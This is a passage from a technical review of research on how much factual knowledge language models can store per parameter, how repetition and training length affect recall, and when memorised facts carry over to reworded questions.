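parameters. The facts contain N × log2(n) bits, because each object is one of n equally likely entities. The table below applies these formulas to the smallest and largest datasets.

| | 45 facts | 49,920 facts |
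|---|---|---|
| Entities | 15 | 16,640 |
| Width | 3.3 | 19 |
| Parameters in the embedding table | 60 | 316,217 |
| Other parameters | 183 | 4,617 |
| Bits in the facts | 176 | 700,000 |
| Bits per parameter, without the embedding table | 1.0 | 152 |
| Bits per parameter, with the embedding table | 0.72 | 2.18 |

The figure of 152 bits per parameter cannot be a storage capacity, because 4,617 parameters at 32 bits each can hold at most 147,744 bits, about a fifth of the 700,000. Most of the information must therefore be in the embedding table. Storage also cannot outgrow the number of parameters indefinitely, because at a fixed precision of b bits, P parameters can hold at most b × P bits.

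When all parameters are counted, the large dataset gives almost the same number of bits per parameter as Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. Basareh and colleagues report that this number rises from 0.72 to 1.80 over the five smallest datasets and then stays between 2.04 and 2.19 for the six largest. Their statistical test rejects two curves that keep rising and accepts two that level off. Storage is therefore not proportional to parameters for tiny datasets, where even the narrowest working model has more parameters than it needs, but it is roughly proportional from about 1,500 facts upwards.

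Proportional storage predicts the logarithmic growth in width. With three relations, each entity is the subject of three facts, which contain 3 × log2(n) bits. If the entity's row stores 2 bits per number, it needs 1.5 × log2(n) numbers. For 16,640 entities, that is 21 numbers, close to the 19 that the researchers found. Each new entity adds a row, so the width only has to grow enough for each row to specify an object from a longer list.

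The total parameter count also explains most of why storage grows more slowly than the number of layers. At a width of 8, going from 1 layer to 16 multiplies the total number of parameters by only 9.4, because the embedding table grows more slowly than the layers. The stored information grows 8.9-fold, since each fact also contains more bits when there are more entities to choose from. Bits per parameter stay between 1.9 and 2.4 at every depth.

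### The same number of facts with a smaller vocabulary

If the embedding table stores most of the facts, a model with a smaller table should need more parameters elsewhere to store the same number. Basareh and colleagues tested whether vocabulary size affected their results by shrinking the vocabulary 48-fold. They used fewer entities and more relations but kept the number of facts at 9,216.

The next table shows the parameters and bits calculated from the reported widths, along with the width a model would need if it stored exactly 2 bits per parameter.

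| Entities | Relations | Width found | Width at 2 bits per parameter | Parameters in the embedding table | Other parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,216 | 1 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 55,300 | 500 | 2.17 |
| 3,072 | 3 | 15.3 | 16.3 | 47,200 | 3,100 | 2.13 |
| 576 | 16 | 38.0 | 39.2 | 22,500 | 17,900 | 2.09 |
| 288 | 32 | 44.0 | 43.8 | 14,100 | 23,900 | 1.98 |
| 144 | 64 | 46.3 | 44.0 | 9,600 | 26,500 | 1.83 |
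| 96 | 96 | 45.0 | 42.4 | 8,600 | 25,000 | 1.81 |

Non-embedding parameters rose almost 50-fold while the number of facts stayed the same, but bits per parameter fell by only a sixth. A rule of 2 bits per parameter predicts every width in the table to within 9%, including the slight drop at the end. The researchers' logarithmic formula for the effect of entities and relations failed their statistical test.

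Ordinary language models have a fixed vocabulary and spell most names with several tokens. A new person therefore doesn't add a row to the embedding table, and the facts about that person have to fit into parameters the model already has. Once the facts outgrow the table, the 2-bit rule implies that width must grow roughly as the square root of the number of facts. Basareh and colleagues note that they did not test how width grows with a fixed table.

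The last dataset in the table closely resembles the one in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, where the input was a pair of symbols from a set of about 100 and the answer was another symbol chosen at random. But the two experiments got 1.81 and 0.785 bits per parameter. The scoring can't explain much of this gap, because a model that always picks the right answer but gives it a probability of only one half loses 1 bit out of about 6.6. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the models and their training.

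Another experiment by Basareh and colleagues suggests that the choice of model can matter a lot. They repeated the width search with OLMo-3, a newer design, on datasets of up to 6,240 facts. For the largest, OLMo-3 needed a width of only 6, compared with 14.3 for GPT-2. That is about 2.7 bits per parameter if the model has separate input and output tables, or about 5.3 if it uses one table for both. Both figures exceed 2.3, which no model passed in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, so 2 bits per parameter is not a universal constant.

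### Whether earlier studies trained too little

Basareh and colleagues attribute earlier findings of proportional growth to short training and limited tuning. Allen-Zhu and Li's standard run had 1,000 exposures, a fortieth of the maximum in the new study. Lu and colleagues, who also trained models on relational facts, made only 50 to 200 passes over the data when measuring how storage grows with model size. Morris and colleagues used a fixed number of steps, so their models saw each item less often in larger datasets.

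To support the charge, the Purdue team repeated the width search but tuned only the learning rate and batch size, which they say is all that Lu and colleagues and Morris and colleagues tuned. The models then needed to be much wider, and the number of parameters outside the embedding table grew roughly as the number of facts to the power 1.5. The full search had also adjusted weight decay and how the learning rate fell during training. Random batches were another problem, because an unlucky draw could make the loss jump and take many steps to recover. Using every fact at every step removed these jumps and let the models be narrower.

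This is good evidence that poor training can make a model look too small for its data, but it doesn't explain the earlier results. With limited tuning, storage grew less than in proportion to parameters, whereas the earlier studies found proportional growth. Allen-Zhu and Li had also tuned weight decay somewhat. Above all, 40 times as many exposures and a far more thorough search still produced about 2 bits per parameter in a GPT-2-style model. If short training had kept the earlier models far below their capacity, this longer training should have produced a much higher figure.

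### What the theory allows

Basareh and colleagues also appeal to a theorem that seems to rule out proportional storage. Kajitsuka and Sato prove in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) that a transformer can memorise one label for each of N inputs with about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, so a million yes-or-no facts would need only about a thousand parameters.

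However, each of those parameters needs about √N bits of precision, so the thousand parameters in this example would have about a thousand bits each, or a million in total. No method could use fewer, because N random yes-or-no answers contain N bits. The construction packs many answers into the digits of one very long number, then uses many layers to read out the digits it needs.

Kajitsuka and Sato also consider the case where each parameter has only about B bits. They divide the facts into N/B² groups and build a small network for each group, using about B parameters of B bits each. This gives N/B² × B = N/B parameters in total. When B is fixed, as it is in ordinary training, the number of parameters is again proportional to the number of facts. The theorem therefore agrees with the measurements when both are expressed in bits.

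*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, by Eshaan Nichani, Jason Lee and Alberto Bietti, assumes instead that each token has a random embedding that training cannot change, so the facts have to be stored in the attention or feed-forward layers. The paper proves that a one-layer transformer can recall every fact if either kind of layer has parameters roughly in proportion to the number of facts. In its experiments, the number of facts stored grew in proportion to the total number of parameters, and parameters in one kind of layer could substitute for parameters in the other. Nichani and colleagues object that training cannot find constructions like Kajitsuka and Sato's at realistic precision.

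These results are compatible with the logarithmic widths because they concern different parameters. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer models on eight random facts about each of 128 to 32,768 subjects, and looked for the smallest width that gave 95% accuracy. That width grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects when training could change the input embeddings, and as a power of that number when the researchers froze the embeddings at random values.

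How quickly the model's width grew with the number of subjects depended on the feed-forward layer. When the researchers fixed the size of its hidden layer at 64, the width grew roughly in proportion to the number of subjects, and the number of parameters outside the tables grew roughly in proportion to the width. When they made the hidden layer four times the model's width, the width grew roughly as the square root of the number of subjects, and the number of parameters grew as the square of the width. In both cases, the number of parameters grew roughly in proportion to the number of subjects, as proportional storage predicts.

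Ravfogel and colleagues then tested where the model stored the facts. They replaced all the facts with new ones, calculated new embeddings that contained them, and left the rest of the trained model unchanged. The model answered many questions about the new facts correctly without further training. Its feed-forward layer had learned to pick out the answer to a given relation from whatever facts the embedding contained. They acknowledge that moving facts into the embeddings leaves the total number of parameters about the same.

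### Facts that imply other facts

All of these figures describe random facts, which a model cannot compress. Basareh and colleagues also tried two kinds of data in which some facts follow from others. In the first, every relation was symmetric, like "is a sibling of", so each fact implied its reverse. In the second, facts under one relation followed from pairs of facts under the other two, just as knowing who someone's parent is, and who that parent's mother is, tells you who their grandmother is.

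A perfect learner could store half of the symmetric facts and two thirds of the two-hop facts, and work out the rest. With 360 or more facts, models needed less width for both kinds of data than for random facts, a gap the researchers describe as large and consistent. The three smallest datasets showed no clear saving, perhaps because storing a rule also takes capacity, and with so few facts the rule saves too little to make up for it.

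The saving also disappeared when the researchers tuned only the learning rate and batch size, and the model then needed the same width for all three kinds of data. A model can therefore have regular data and enough room, and still store each fact separately because of how it was trained. This is evidence against the idea that a shortage of space is enough to make a model generalise.

The models trained on every fact, including those they could have inferred, so the experiment measures only how compactly they stored the facts. It does not test whether a model that had learned who someone's mother and grandparent were could name that person's grandmother without having trained on that fact.

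## Whether more training can make up for a smaller model

If storage is roughly proportional to parameters, a small model can never hold as many facts as a much larger one. But many models finish training well below their storage limit, so a small model trained for longer might still match a large one trained briefly. That depends on what the extra training consists of. More exposures to facts bring a model closer to its storage limit, and more fresh text lowers its average loss, but model size limits both gains. Repeating the same text too often can even make a model worse at predicting new text.

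Suppose a developer doubles the number of training steps. If the extra steps repeat the same text, the model sees each fact twice as many times but sees nothing new. If they use new web pages, the model sees twice as much distinct text, but it sees a fact more times only if the new pages mention it. If the developer doubles the steps by halving the batch size, the model sees the same text the same number of times.

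### Exposures and the ceiling

In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models with 20 million to 500 million parameters on a table listing 22 fields, such as founding date, legal representative and longitude, for 10 million real companies. Each training example gave a company's name and a field, and the model had to produce the value exactly. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts it could learn with at least 95% recall.

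For a fixed number of passes through the facts, capacity grew linearly with model size. A line fitted to models with up to about 38 million parameters outside the embedding table also predicted the capacity of a model with 308 million. The effect of further passes followed a different curve:

C = C* − a × e^(−b × passes)

C is the capacity, C* is its ceiling, and a and b are constants. Every pass closes the same fraction of the remaining gap between C and C*. If 200 passes halved the gap, for example, 400 would leave a quarter of it and 1,000 about 3%. In the experiments, capacity levelled off at about 1,000 passes. To test the ceiling, the researchers gave a model 10% more facts than C*, and it could not learn them accurately in 3,000 passes. Models memorised almost nothing accurately with fewer than about 35 passes.

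More exposures can therefore make up for fewer parameters, but only to a limited extent. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored twice as much after 1,000 exposures as after 100, so a model that had seen each fact 1,000 times could match one twice its size that had seen each fact 100 times. Once further exposures stop increasing what either model stores, only more parameters will help.

Lu and colleagues also measured how many Wikidata facts models could memorise in 100 passes, and extrapolated the linear trend to all 15 billion facts. They estimate that memorising all of Wikidata would take 1,000 billion parameters outside the embedding table, which is over 3,000 times the size of their largest model and about 67 parameters per fact. At 1 bit per parameter, Allen-Zhu and Li's figure for 100 exposures, 67 parameters could store 67 bits, more than an entire invented biography contains. The estimate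 therefore looks high, unless many Wikidata values are long names or codes. But many facts get far fewer than 100 exposures in ordinary training, so the broader conclusion that models of normal size will not memorise every public fact seems safe.

Long training did not lead the models to save space on facts that were the reverse of each other. After 1,000 passes, a model trained on who represents each company and which company each person represents recalled no more than a model trained on the two kinds of fact about different companies. Models did save space on closely related fields, such as a company's type and its type code. Basareh and colleagues found savings on symmetric facts only after thorough tuning, so training settings may matter more for these savings than the number of passes.

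Extra training steps can also erase facts. A 30-million-parameter model trained on book authors recalled 76% of them, but none after further training on company longitudes alone.

Training on more distinct facts instead improves a model's guesses about companies that were not in the training data. The models could sometimes give correct values for such companies, for instance by inferring a longitude from a place name in the company's name. Loss on these companies fell as a power law in the number of distinct training facts. A developer should therefore add companies to improve guesses about unseen ones, and train for more passes to improve recall of a fixed list.

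### The plateau before facts are learned

Models may show no sign of learning individual facts for a long stretch of training. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a model with 44 million parameters outside the embedding table on invented biographies, then tested it on each person's details in wordings it had not seen for that person. The model quickly learned how common each value was, such as how many people were born in each city. Its loss then stayed for a long time at the lowest level possible without information about individuals. It began to link people to their own birthplaces and employers only after this plateau.

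The length of the plateau was almost proportional to the number of people. With twice as many people, each person appears half as often, so the plateau ended after roughly the same number of exposures per person. If training stops just before the plateau ends, the model could wrongly appear too small to learn the facts.

During the plateau, the model was learning which earlier words to use. To predict a birthplace, it has to use the person's name, which may be several words back. The researchers saved one model's attention patterns, which determine how much it draws on each earlier word, at several points in training. They then trained new models that had to use these patterns from the start. The plateau disappeared when the patterns came from after the original model's plateau. Patterns from very early in training made learning slower than untrained patterns did, because at that stage the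 original model relied on the words that name the attribute and paid little attention to the person's name.

The plateau was shorter when some people appeared in the training data more often than others. Zucchet and colleagues made each person's frequency proportional to 1/rank^α, so α = 0 gives everyone the same frequency and α = 1 gives Zipf's law. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the number of people. The model probably learns how to look up a name from the people who appear most often, and can then use this skill for everyone else. But uneven data has few examples of rare people, so the model learns facts more slowly after the plateau.

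Zucchet and colleagues found that a model trained on biographies learned more when it saw a subset of the people first and then everyone equally often than it did with any fixed distribution they compared. The gain was largest when there were many people and the model had only begun to learn about them. In such cases, a better order of training partly substitutes for a longer run. A larger model would probably not avoid the plateau, since the plateau's length depended more on the data than on model size. The researchers expect similar plateaus with ordinary text, but they trained only on biographies.

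### When more insertions lower the score

Lv and colleagues report that more exposures can also do harm, unlike in the results described so far. They first removed from the training text paragraphs that already contained any of their 28,108 facts. They then trained models with 137 million to 3 billion parameters, inserting each fact 10, 100, 200, 500, 1,000 or 10,000 times. Accuracy rose with the number of insertions, reached a peak and then fell, eventually below that of a model that had never seen the facts. The researchers call this memory collapse. Larger models reached the peak after fewer insertions.

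They describe accuracy P after F insertions by

P(F) = a × F^b × e^(−cF)

where a, b and c are fitted separately for each model. F^b represents the benefit of repetition, and the exponential represents the harm. The slope is

dP/dF = a × F^(b−1) × e^(−cF) × (b − cF)

which is zero at F = b/c, so accuracy is highest there. If b were 0.1 and c were 0.0002, the peak would come at 500 insertions.

This curve fitted the data better than four alternatives, with an R² of 0.97, but it cannot be accurate far from the peak. With the constants in the example, accuracy at 10,000 insertions would be a fifth of its highest value. If the peak were 40%, accuracy would fall to 8%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The formula also gives an accuracy of zero for facts the model has never seen.

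Lv and colleagues fitted a second formula to predict the best number of insertions for larger models: F = A/C^α + E, where C is the training compute. In the main experiment, every model trained on 58 billion tokens, so compute rose only with model size. When they increased the corpus to 75 and 100 billion tokens, compute rose again, but the best number of insertions went up instead of down. A formula that depends on compute alone cannot describe both results.

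### What could cause the decline

The inserted facts took up too little of the training text to have crowded out ordinary language. A sentence such as "The capital of France is Paris" has perhaps 10 to 15 tokens, so inserting every fact 10,000 times would add between 2.8 and 4.2 billion tokens, or about 5 to 7% of the training text. The share falls to about 0.5 to 0.7% at 1,000 insertions and 0.05 to 0.07% at 100.

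Lack of storage is an even less likely cause. Even at a high estimate of 50 bits each, the 28,108 facts contain about 1.4 million bits, and the smallest model could hold about 274 million bits at 2 bits per parameter.

The wording of the facts is a better explanation. In the main experiment, each relation had a single template, so a model could see "The color of Angel is white" 10,000 times in exactly those words. The test then asked "What is the color of Angel?" A model may learn the sentence so rigidly that it cannot use the fact to answer a question, as happened with some of Allen-Zhu and Li's models. In that case, generalisation falls even though the sentence is still memorised. Asking the models to complete the original sentences would show whether this had happened.

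Studies of exact recall support this reading. Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters on strings that occurred between 2 and 900 times in the training data. The share that the models could reproduce rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies, and by 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. Lu and colleagues used the same wording in training and in the test, and their models likewise did not lose their facts after 1,000 passes.

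Lv and colleagues did try varied wording, and concluded that it makes little difference.

| Model size | 1 template | 10 templates | 100 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 378 million | 36.0% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| 562 million | 34.2% | 38.0% | 37.8% |

These differences are larger than they look. If a model picks at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 34.2% means it knows about 12% of the facts, and 38.0% means about 17%. More importantly, every fact in this comparison had only 100 insertions. Varied wording would matter most at 1,000 or 10,000 insertions, where a model has far more chances to overlearn a single sentence.

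The multiple-choice test may add to the problem, because a model can fail it by rating a common answer too highly. Thousands of insertions covering six kinds of fact, including colours, shapes and materials, may teach the model which values are common as well as which value belongs to which subject. If the wrong options are often common values, accuracy could fall below 25%. Asking for the answer directly would avoid this possible problem.

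The larger models may have declined sooner because all the models shared the same settings, including a maximum learning rate of 0.0003. Neither the wording nor the test explains the difference. Lu and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each size, and their best rate on Wikidata fell from 0.003 for the smallest model to 0.0003 for the half-billion-parameter model. If the same pattern held here, the shared rate was too low for Lv and colleagues' smallest model and too high for their largest. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) similarly argues that fixed settings across model sizes lead to poor recommendations in research on repeated data.

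The published settings also leave the number of steps unclear. They list 512 sequences per processor, 128 processors, four batches per update and sequences of up to 8,192 tokens. If these figures are taken literally, each step would use about 2.1 billion tokens and the run would last only 27 steps, although the warm-up alone reportedly took 2,000. If 512 was instead the total batch size, the run had about 14,000 steps.

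The fixed amount of text is another possible reason for the earlier decline. Every model trained on 58 billion tokens, so the smallest had 423 tokens per parameter and the largest about 20. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, mixed repeated text on mathematics, medicine and other subjects with fresh web pages. They found that the best number of repeats fell as models grew if all models trained on the same number of tokens, but rose slightly if the tokens grew in proportion to model size. Lv and colleagues' longer runs, in which the peak moved to more insertions, fit this pattern, but the comparison is loose because Li and colleagues used at most seven repeats and measured loss on new text instead of recall.

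Most likely, heavy repetition of one sentence made the facts hard to retrieve in another form, and the shared learning rate and amount of text affected when this began. Lv and colleagues' results are a good reason to avoid repeating one template thousands of times, but weak evidence that models forget facts because they have seen them too often.

### Repetition and loss on new text

There is much better evidence that repetition can harm a model's predictions of new text. A model harmed in this way can still recall the repeated text well, and that recall may even cause the harm.

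Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on data in which 90% of the tokens were unique and 10% came from a small set of repeated text. Loss on new text was highest at an intermediate number of repeats. They expressed this harm as a reduction in the effective number of parameters, as if the repeated text had made the model smaller. They also linked it to damaged induction heads, the attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

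Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with the amount of training text set according to model size. They again took 10% of the tokens from a repeated set, so more repeats meant a smaller set. For a model with 34 million parameters, the worst combination was about 50,000 tokens repeated 1,400 times. For one with 344 million, it was about 4.5 million tokens repeated 155 times. Over this range, the most harmful number of repeats was almost inversely proportional to model size and barely depended on training length.

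The worst repetition raised loss by only 1 to 4%, but even a small improvement in loss takes a lot of compute. Although 90% of its training text was fresh, the largest model, at 20 tokens per parameter, did only as well as one trained without repeats on 67% of the compute.

A plausible explanation for the peak is that a medium-sized set is large enough to keep changing the model and repetitive enough to teach it incidental details of particular documents. A tiny set does little harm once the model has memorised it, like Allen-Zhu and Li's repeated junk biographies, and a large set that repeats only a few times is almost as good as fresh text. Chudnovsky and colleagues show that a simple linear regression with duplicated examples has a similar peak, so such a peak doesn't require anything specific to language models. It can also occur well before the model is full. At about 4.4 bits per token,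 the most harmful set for the largest model contains about 20 million bits, roughly 3% of what that model could hold at 2 bits per parameter.

When all the text repeats, the choice between a larger model and a longer run becomes explicit. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for repetition to the Chinchilla formula. Its simplest version is

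L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

where U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and P measures how harmful repetition is. Another pass lowers the third term by less each time, but always adds P × N/U to the fourth. Setting the derivative with respect to R to zero gives the best number of passes:

1 + R = [β × B × U^(1−β) / (P × N)]^(1/(1+β))

With β between 0.3 and 0.37, doubling model size reduces the best number of passes by about 40%. Small models can therefore make use of more passes, but they can still have a higher loss than larger models. With 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed computing budget, a model with 700 million parameters trained for 10 passes had a loss of 3.02 nats, while one with 2.2 billion parameters trained for 3 passes had a loss of 2.88 nats.

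Stronger weight decay changes this balance. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%, though it also made models slightly worse when they saw each text only once. The researchers compared the best plans their full formula recommended for each setting, given 250 million distinct tokens and a fixed budget. A 1-billion-parameter model trained for 6 passes with strong weight decay reached a loss of 3.01, lower than the 3.14 reached by a 3-billion-parameter model trained for 2 passes with ordinary weight decay. So a smaller model with more training can outperform a larger one that has poor settings.

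Repeating text is also safer when it is mixed with fresh text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports over 2,000 runs that mixed a scarce kind of text with abundant ordinary text. Models could benefit from 15 to 20 repeats of the scarce text, compared with about four under an older rule of thumb for training on a single repeated source. Larger models began to overfit sooner, but reached a lower loss before that point.

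Extra training steps can make a model considerably worse when most of the text repeats. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, took 80% of the training tokens from a fixed set of 100 million. On mathematical and scientific text, a 50-million-parameter model did better with 16 passes through this set than with 8. A 520-million-parameter model did about 0.5 nats worse with 16, even though that run was twice as long and contained twice as much fresh text.

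The best amount of repetition in a small trial run can therefore be wrong for a larger model. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) gives another reason for this. If a small run and a full-sized run use the same mixture and the same scarce source, the full-sized run repeats that source more often because it is longer. Small runs predict the best mixture better when they repeat the source as many times as the full-sized run does.

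### With unlimited fresh text

With enough fresh text, repetition stops being a problem, and the Chinchilla formula gives a limit on how far a small model can go. As D grows without end, the term B/D^β falls to zero, but A/N^α stays. The smallest model that could match a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens therefore has a size N_min that satisfies

A/N_min^α = A/(10^9)^α + B/(2 × 10^10)^β

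The two terms on the right are 0.354 and 0.536 with the rounded constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. Besiroglu and colleagues found more precise exponents, 0.3392 and 0.2849, in the paper's source files, and the rounding alone changes the result noticeably. Their corrected fit gives 0.357 and 0.356 for the two terms.

| Constants | Smallest model that could match |
|---|---|
| 2022, as published | 66 million parameters |
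| 2022, before rounding | 83 million |
| Corrected fit | 137 million |

The published constants imply that a smaller model can match a larger model's loss by training longer only if it is at least a fifteenth of the size. The corrected fit implies a minimum of about a seventh.

A model close to the limit would need an impractical amount of text. The next table uses the corrected fit and compares the compute with that of the 1-billion-parameter model.

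| Parameters | Fresh tokens needed | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1 |
| 500 million | 48 billion | 1.2 times |
| 250 million | 290 billion | 3.6 times |
| 200 million | 920 billion | 9 times |
| 150 million | 40 trillion | 300 times |

A developer who wants a model that costs less to run can halve its size with little extra training compute, but going much below a quarter of the size takes a lot more. The last rows are the least certain, because the formula is based on training runs that used at most 500 billion tokens.

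### The same loss with different knowledge

Two models with the same average loss can have learned different facts. In the corrected fit, the 1-billion-parameter model's avoidable loss comes equally from limited size and limited training. For a model at the 137-million-parameter limit, all of it comes from limited size. The smaller model has probably learned common patterns about as well as it can, while the larger one still has the capacity to learn things that haven't appeared often enough in its training.

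The capacity figures support the same conclusion. The 137-million-parameter model can hold at most about 274 million bits of facts, while the larger model could hold a billion bits after only 100 exposures to each fact.

A fact that occurs once in 100 million tokens appears 200 times in a training run of 20 billion tokens, and 9,200 times in the run of 920 billion that a 200-million-parameter model would need. If only the number of exposures mattered, the smaller model should know such facts better, at least until it ran out of capacity.

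Training on more text of the same kind does not increase the share of the text devoted to a given fact. When that share was too small, Gu and colleagues' 70-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from 3,000 exposures. According to the exponent they measured, a model one-seventh the size of another needs facts to be about ten times as common before it will learn them. If this holds for ordinary text, a small model trained on more text could match a larger model's loss and still never learn many of the rare facts the larger one knows.

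Average loss cannot show whether more training makes up for a smaller model, because rare facts contribute so little to it. Lu and colleagues add that ordinary training text contains an unknown mixture of facts at very different frequencies, so even a precise measurement of loss does not show how many of them a model has stored. A direct test would be to train a small and a large model to the same loss on the same kind of text and compare their recall of facts with known frequencies.

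## When memorised facts carry over to new wordings and inferences

More parameters and more exposures to a fact help a model recall it, but they do not guarantee that the model can answer reworded questions about it or draw inferences from it. The variety of the training text matters most for reworded questions. For conclusions that combine two facts, the number of worked examples in training and the length of training after the model has memorised them matter more. Model size and training length have made almost no difference when a question reverses the order in which the text gave a fact.

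### One wording or several

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) wrote one biography for each of 100,000 invented people, always giving the six facts in the same order. They trained a model with 124 million parameters on the biographies for 540 passes, after which it predicted the first token of each fact correctly over 99% of the time. They then trained it on questions and answers about half of the people, and it correctly answered 9.7% of the same questions about the other half.

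Using a larger model and training it longer did not fix this. A model with 682 million parameters failed in the same way after 1,350 passes over the data, although at 2 bits per parameter it had more than 200 times the capacity needed to store the facts.

Changing the text did. The researchers kept the model and the training settings the same and varied only the biographies.

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
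|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Reordering the sentences helped more than rewording them, but a single shuffle made results slightly worse, probably because the birth date no longer came straight after the name. In the standard order, birth dates were the only kind of fact the model could often retrieve, with 33% correct.

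Mixing questions into the training text from the start also worked. Each person had one biography, and questions about half of the people made up 80% of the training entries. The model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half. It learned the people in the questions first and only later connected the biographies to the question format. Answering questions about memorised facts is hard for a model that stores those facts before it has seen any questions.

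### Where the fact is stored

To find the cause, Allen-Zhu and Li froze the trained models and fitted simple classifiers to their internal states. Each classifier was trained to predict one attribute, such as the person's employer, from the state at one point in the biography.

In the model trained on one biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had linked the employer to all the text before it, roughly as "born on October 2, 1996 and studied at MIT, therefore works for Meta", rather than to the person. A question that gives only the person's name contains none of those cues.

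When each biography appeared in five wordings with its sentences in random orders, classifiers could predict all six attributes almost perfectly before the text had mentioned any of them, because the models now linked the facts to the person's name. In a further test, the researchers gave the models only a name, and the classifiers' accuracy closely followed the models' accuracy on questions.

A model can learn to answer questions about a fact it has seen in only one wording if it has seen similar facts in several. The researchers added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, and left the others with one. They trained the model on questions about celebrities only, yet its accuracy on questions about everyone else rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, so the varied examples have to resemble the facts that appear in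 only one wording. This may be why models trained on the web can answer questions about people whom the web describes only once or twice.

### New facts in a partly trained model

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) took partly trained OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and continued training them with passages of invented facts added to the data. One passage described the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times in identical form, 100 steps apart. Others appeared ten times in different paraphrases, and the rest appeared only once.

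The researchers tracked the probability the model gave to the right ending of three kinds of sentence: one copied from the passage, a rewording of it, and one that required combining several sentences of the passage. All three probabilities jumped after each exposure and then sank. The copied sentence gained most and the combined one least. With paraphrases, the gap between the copied sentence and its rewording almost disappeared. (This is partly built in, since a model that sees paraphrases rarely sees the original sentence.)

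Larger models gained more from each exposure, but more prior training did not increase the gain. OLMo learned no more from a passage after 1.5 trillion tokens of training than after 170 billion, even with the learning rate held constant. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, small transformers memorised faster with practice. If OLMo went through a similar phase, it was over by 170 billion tokens, although the smaller model learned less stably then than it did later.

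Forgetting followed a simple rule. Between t1 and t2 steps after the last exposure, the share of the gain that the model retained fell by

a × log(t2/t1)

so each doubling of the time removed the same share of the original gain. A larger *a* means faster forgetting. The table gives its value for the 7-billion-parameter model after different amounts of earlier training.

| Test sentence | Injected text | 170 billion tokens | 500 billion | 1.5 trillion |
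|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | Identical | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Copied | Paraphrased | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Reworded | Identical | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Reworded | Paraphrased | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Combined | Identical | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Combined | Paraphrased | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Chang and colleagues conclude that models forget facts faster when trained on identical copies than on paraphrases. This holds for the two earlier checkpoints, but at 1.5 trillion tokens paraphrasing made no difference to how fast the model forgot the reworded sentences, and the model forgot the combined ones faster when trained on paraphrases. Identical copies also produced larger initial gains on all three tests. After 2,000 steps, the two kinds of text had led to similar results.

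So variety mattered much less here than it did for Allen-Zhu and Li. The most likely reason is that OLMo had already been trained on billions of varied sentences about other things and may have learned from them to attach facts to names, as the model trained on text about celebrities did. Ten exposures may also be too few for a model to learn one sentence rigidly.

Cutting the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128 made each exposure have a larger effect, but the model forgot faster, especially combined facts. Erasing a fact completely would take dozens of times fewer further tokens. If forgetting depended only on the number of steps, the drop would be 16-fold, because each step used a sixteenth of the text. The larger drop suggests that smaller batches also made forgetting faster per step.

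Chang and colleagues define the learnability threshold as the longest gap between exposures that still allows learning. The idea resembles the overwriting that Huang and colleagues propose, but the results with smaller batches imply that the threshold also depends on batch size.

### The same copies at different sizes

Larger models often train on more text, which makes it hard to separate the effect of size from the effect of seeing a fact more often. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) separated the two by training models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the same web text, into which they inserted the same biographies, book passages and test questions between 0 and 256 times.

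At the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised more on every task, and its memorisation became detectable after fewer copies. But recall still depended heavily on the prompt. After only 16 copies, the larger model supplied a missing fact almost every time when the prompt included all of the biography up to that fact, but it did much worse when given just the person's name. Greater size did not remove the problem that Allen-Zhu and Li found with their probes.

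Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrased biographies. The 8-billion-parameter model answered better from the name alone when trained on paraphrases than on identical copies, but only when the number of copies was high. This fits both earlier results, in which variety made a large difference after hundreds of exposures but little difference after ten.

Repeating questions in one format can lower scores in another. Wei and colleagues inserted multiple-choice questions from WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun or a blank refers to, into training data. When they asked the same questions as sentences with a blank to fill, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. Lv and colleagues saw a similar decline with facts, and the WinoGrande result supports the explanation that Lv's models had learned the sentences too rigidly. Training on paraphrases does not always prevent this kind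 of failure, since a model trained on paraphrased exam questions could not answer the originals.

Training for more steps without more exposures made recall worse. Models recalled passages less well when the same copies were spread through 500 billion tokens rather than 100 billion. By the end of training, a 1-billion-parameter model could no longer recall passages that had appeared only in the first quarter.

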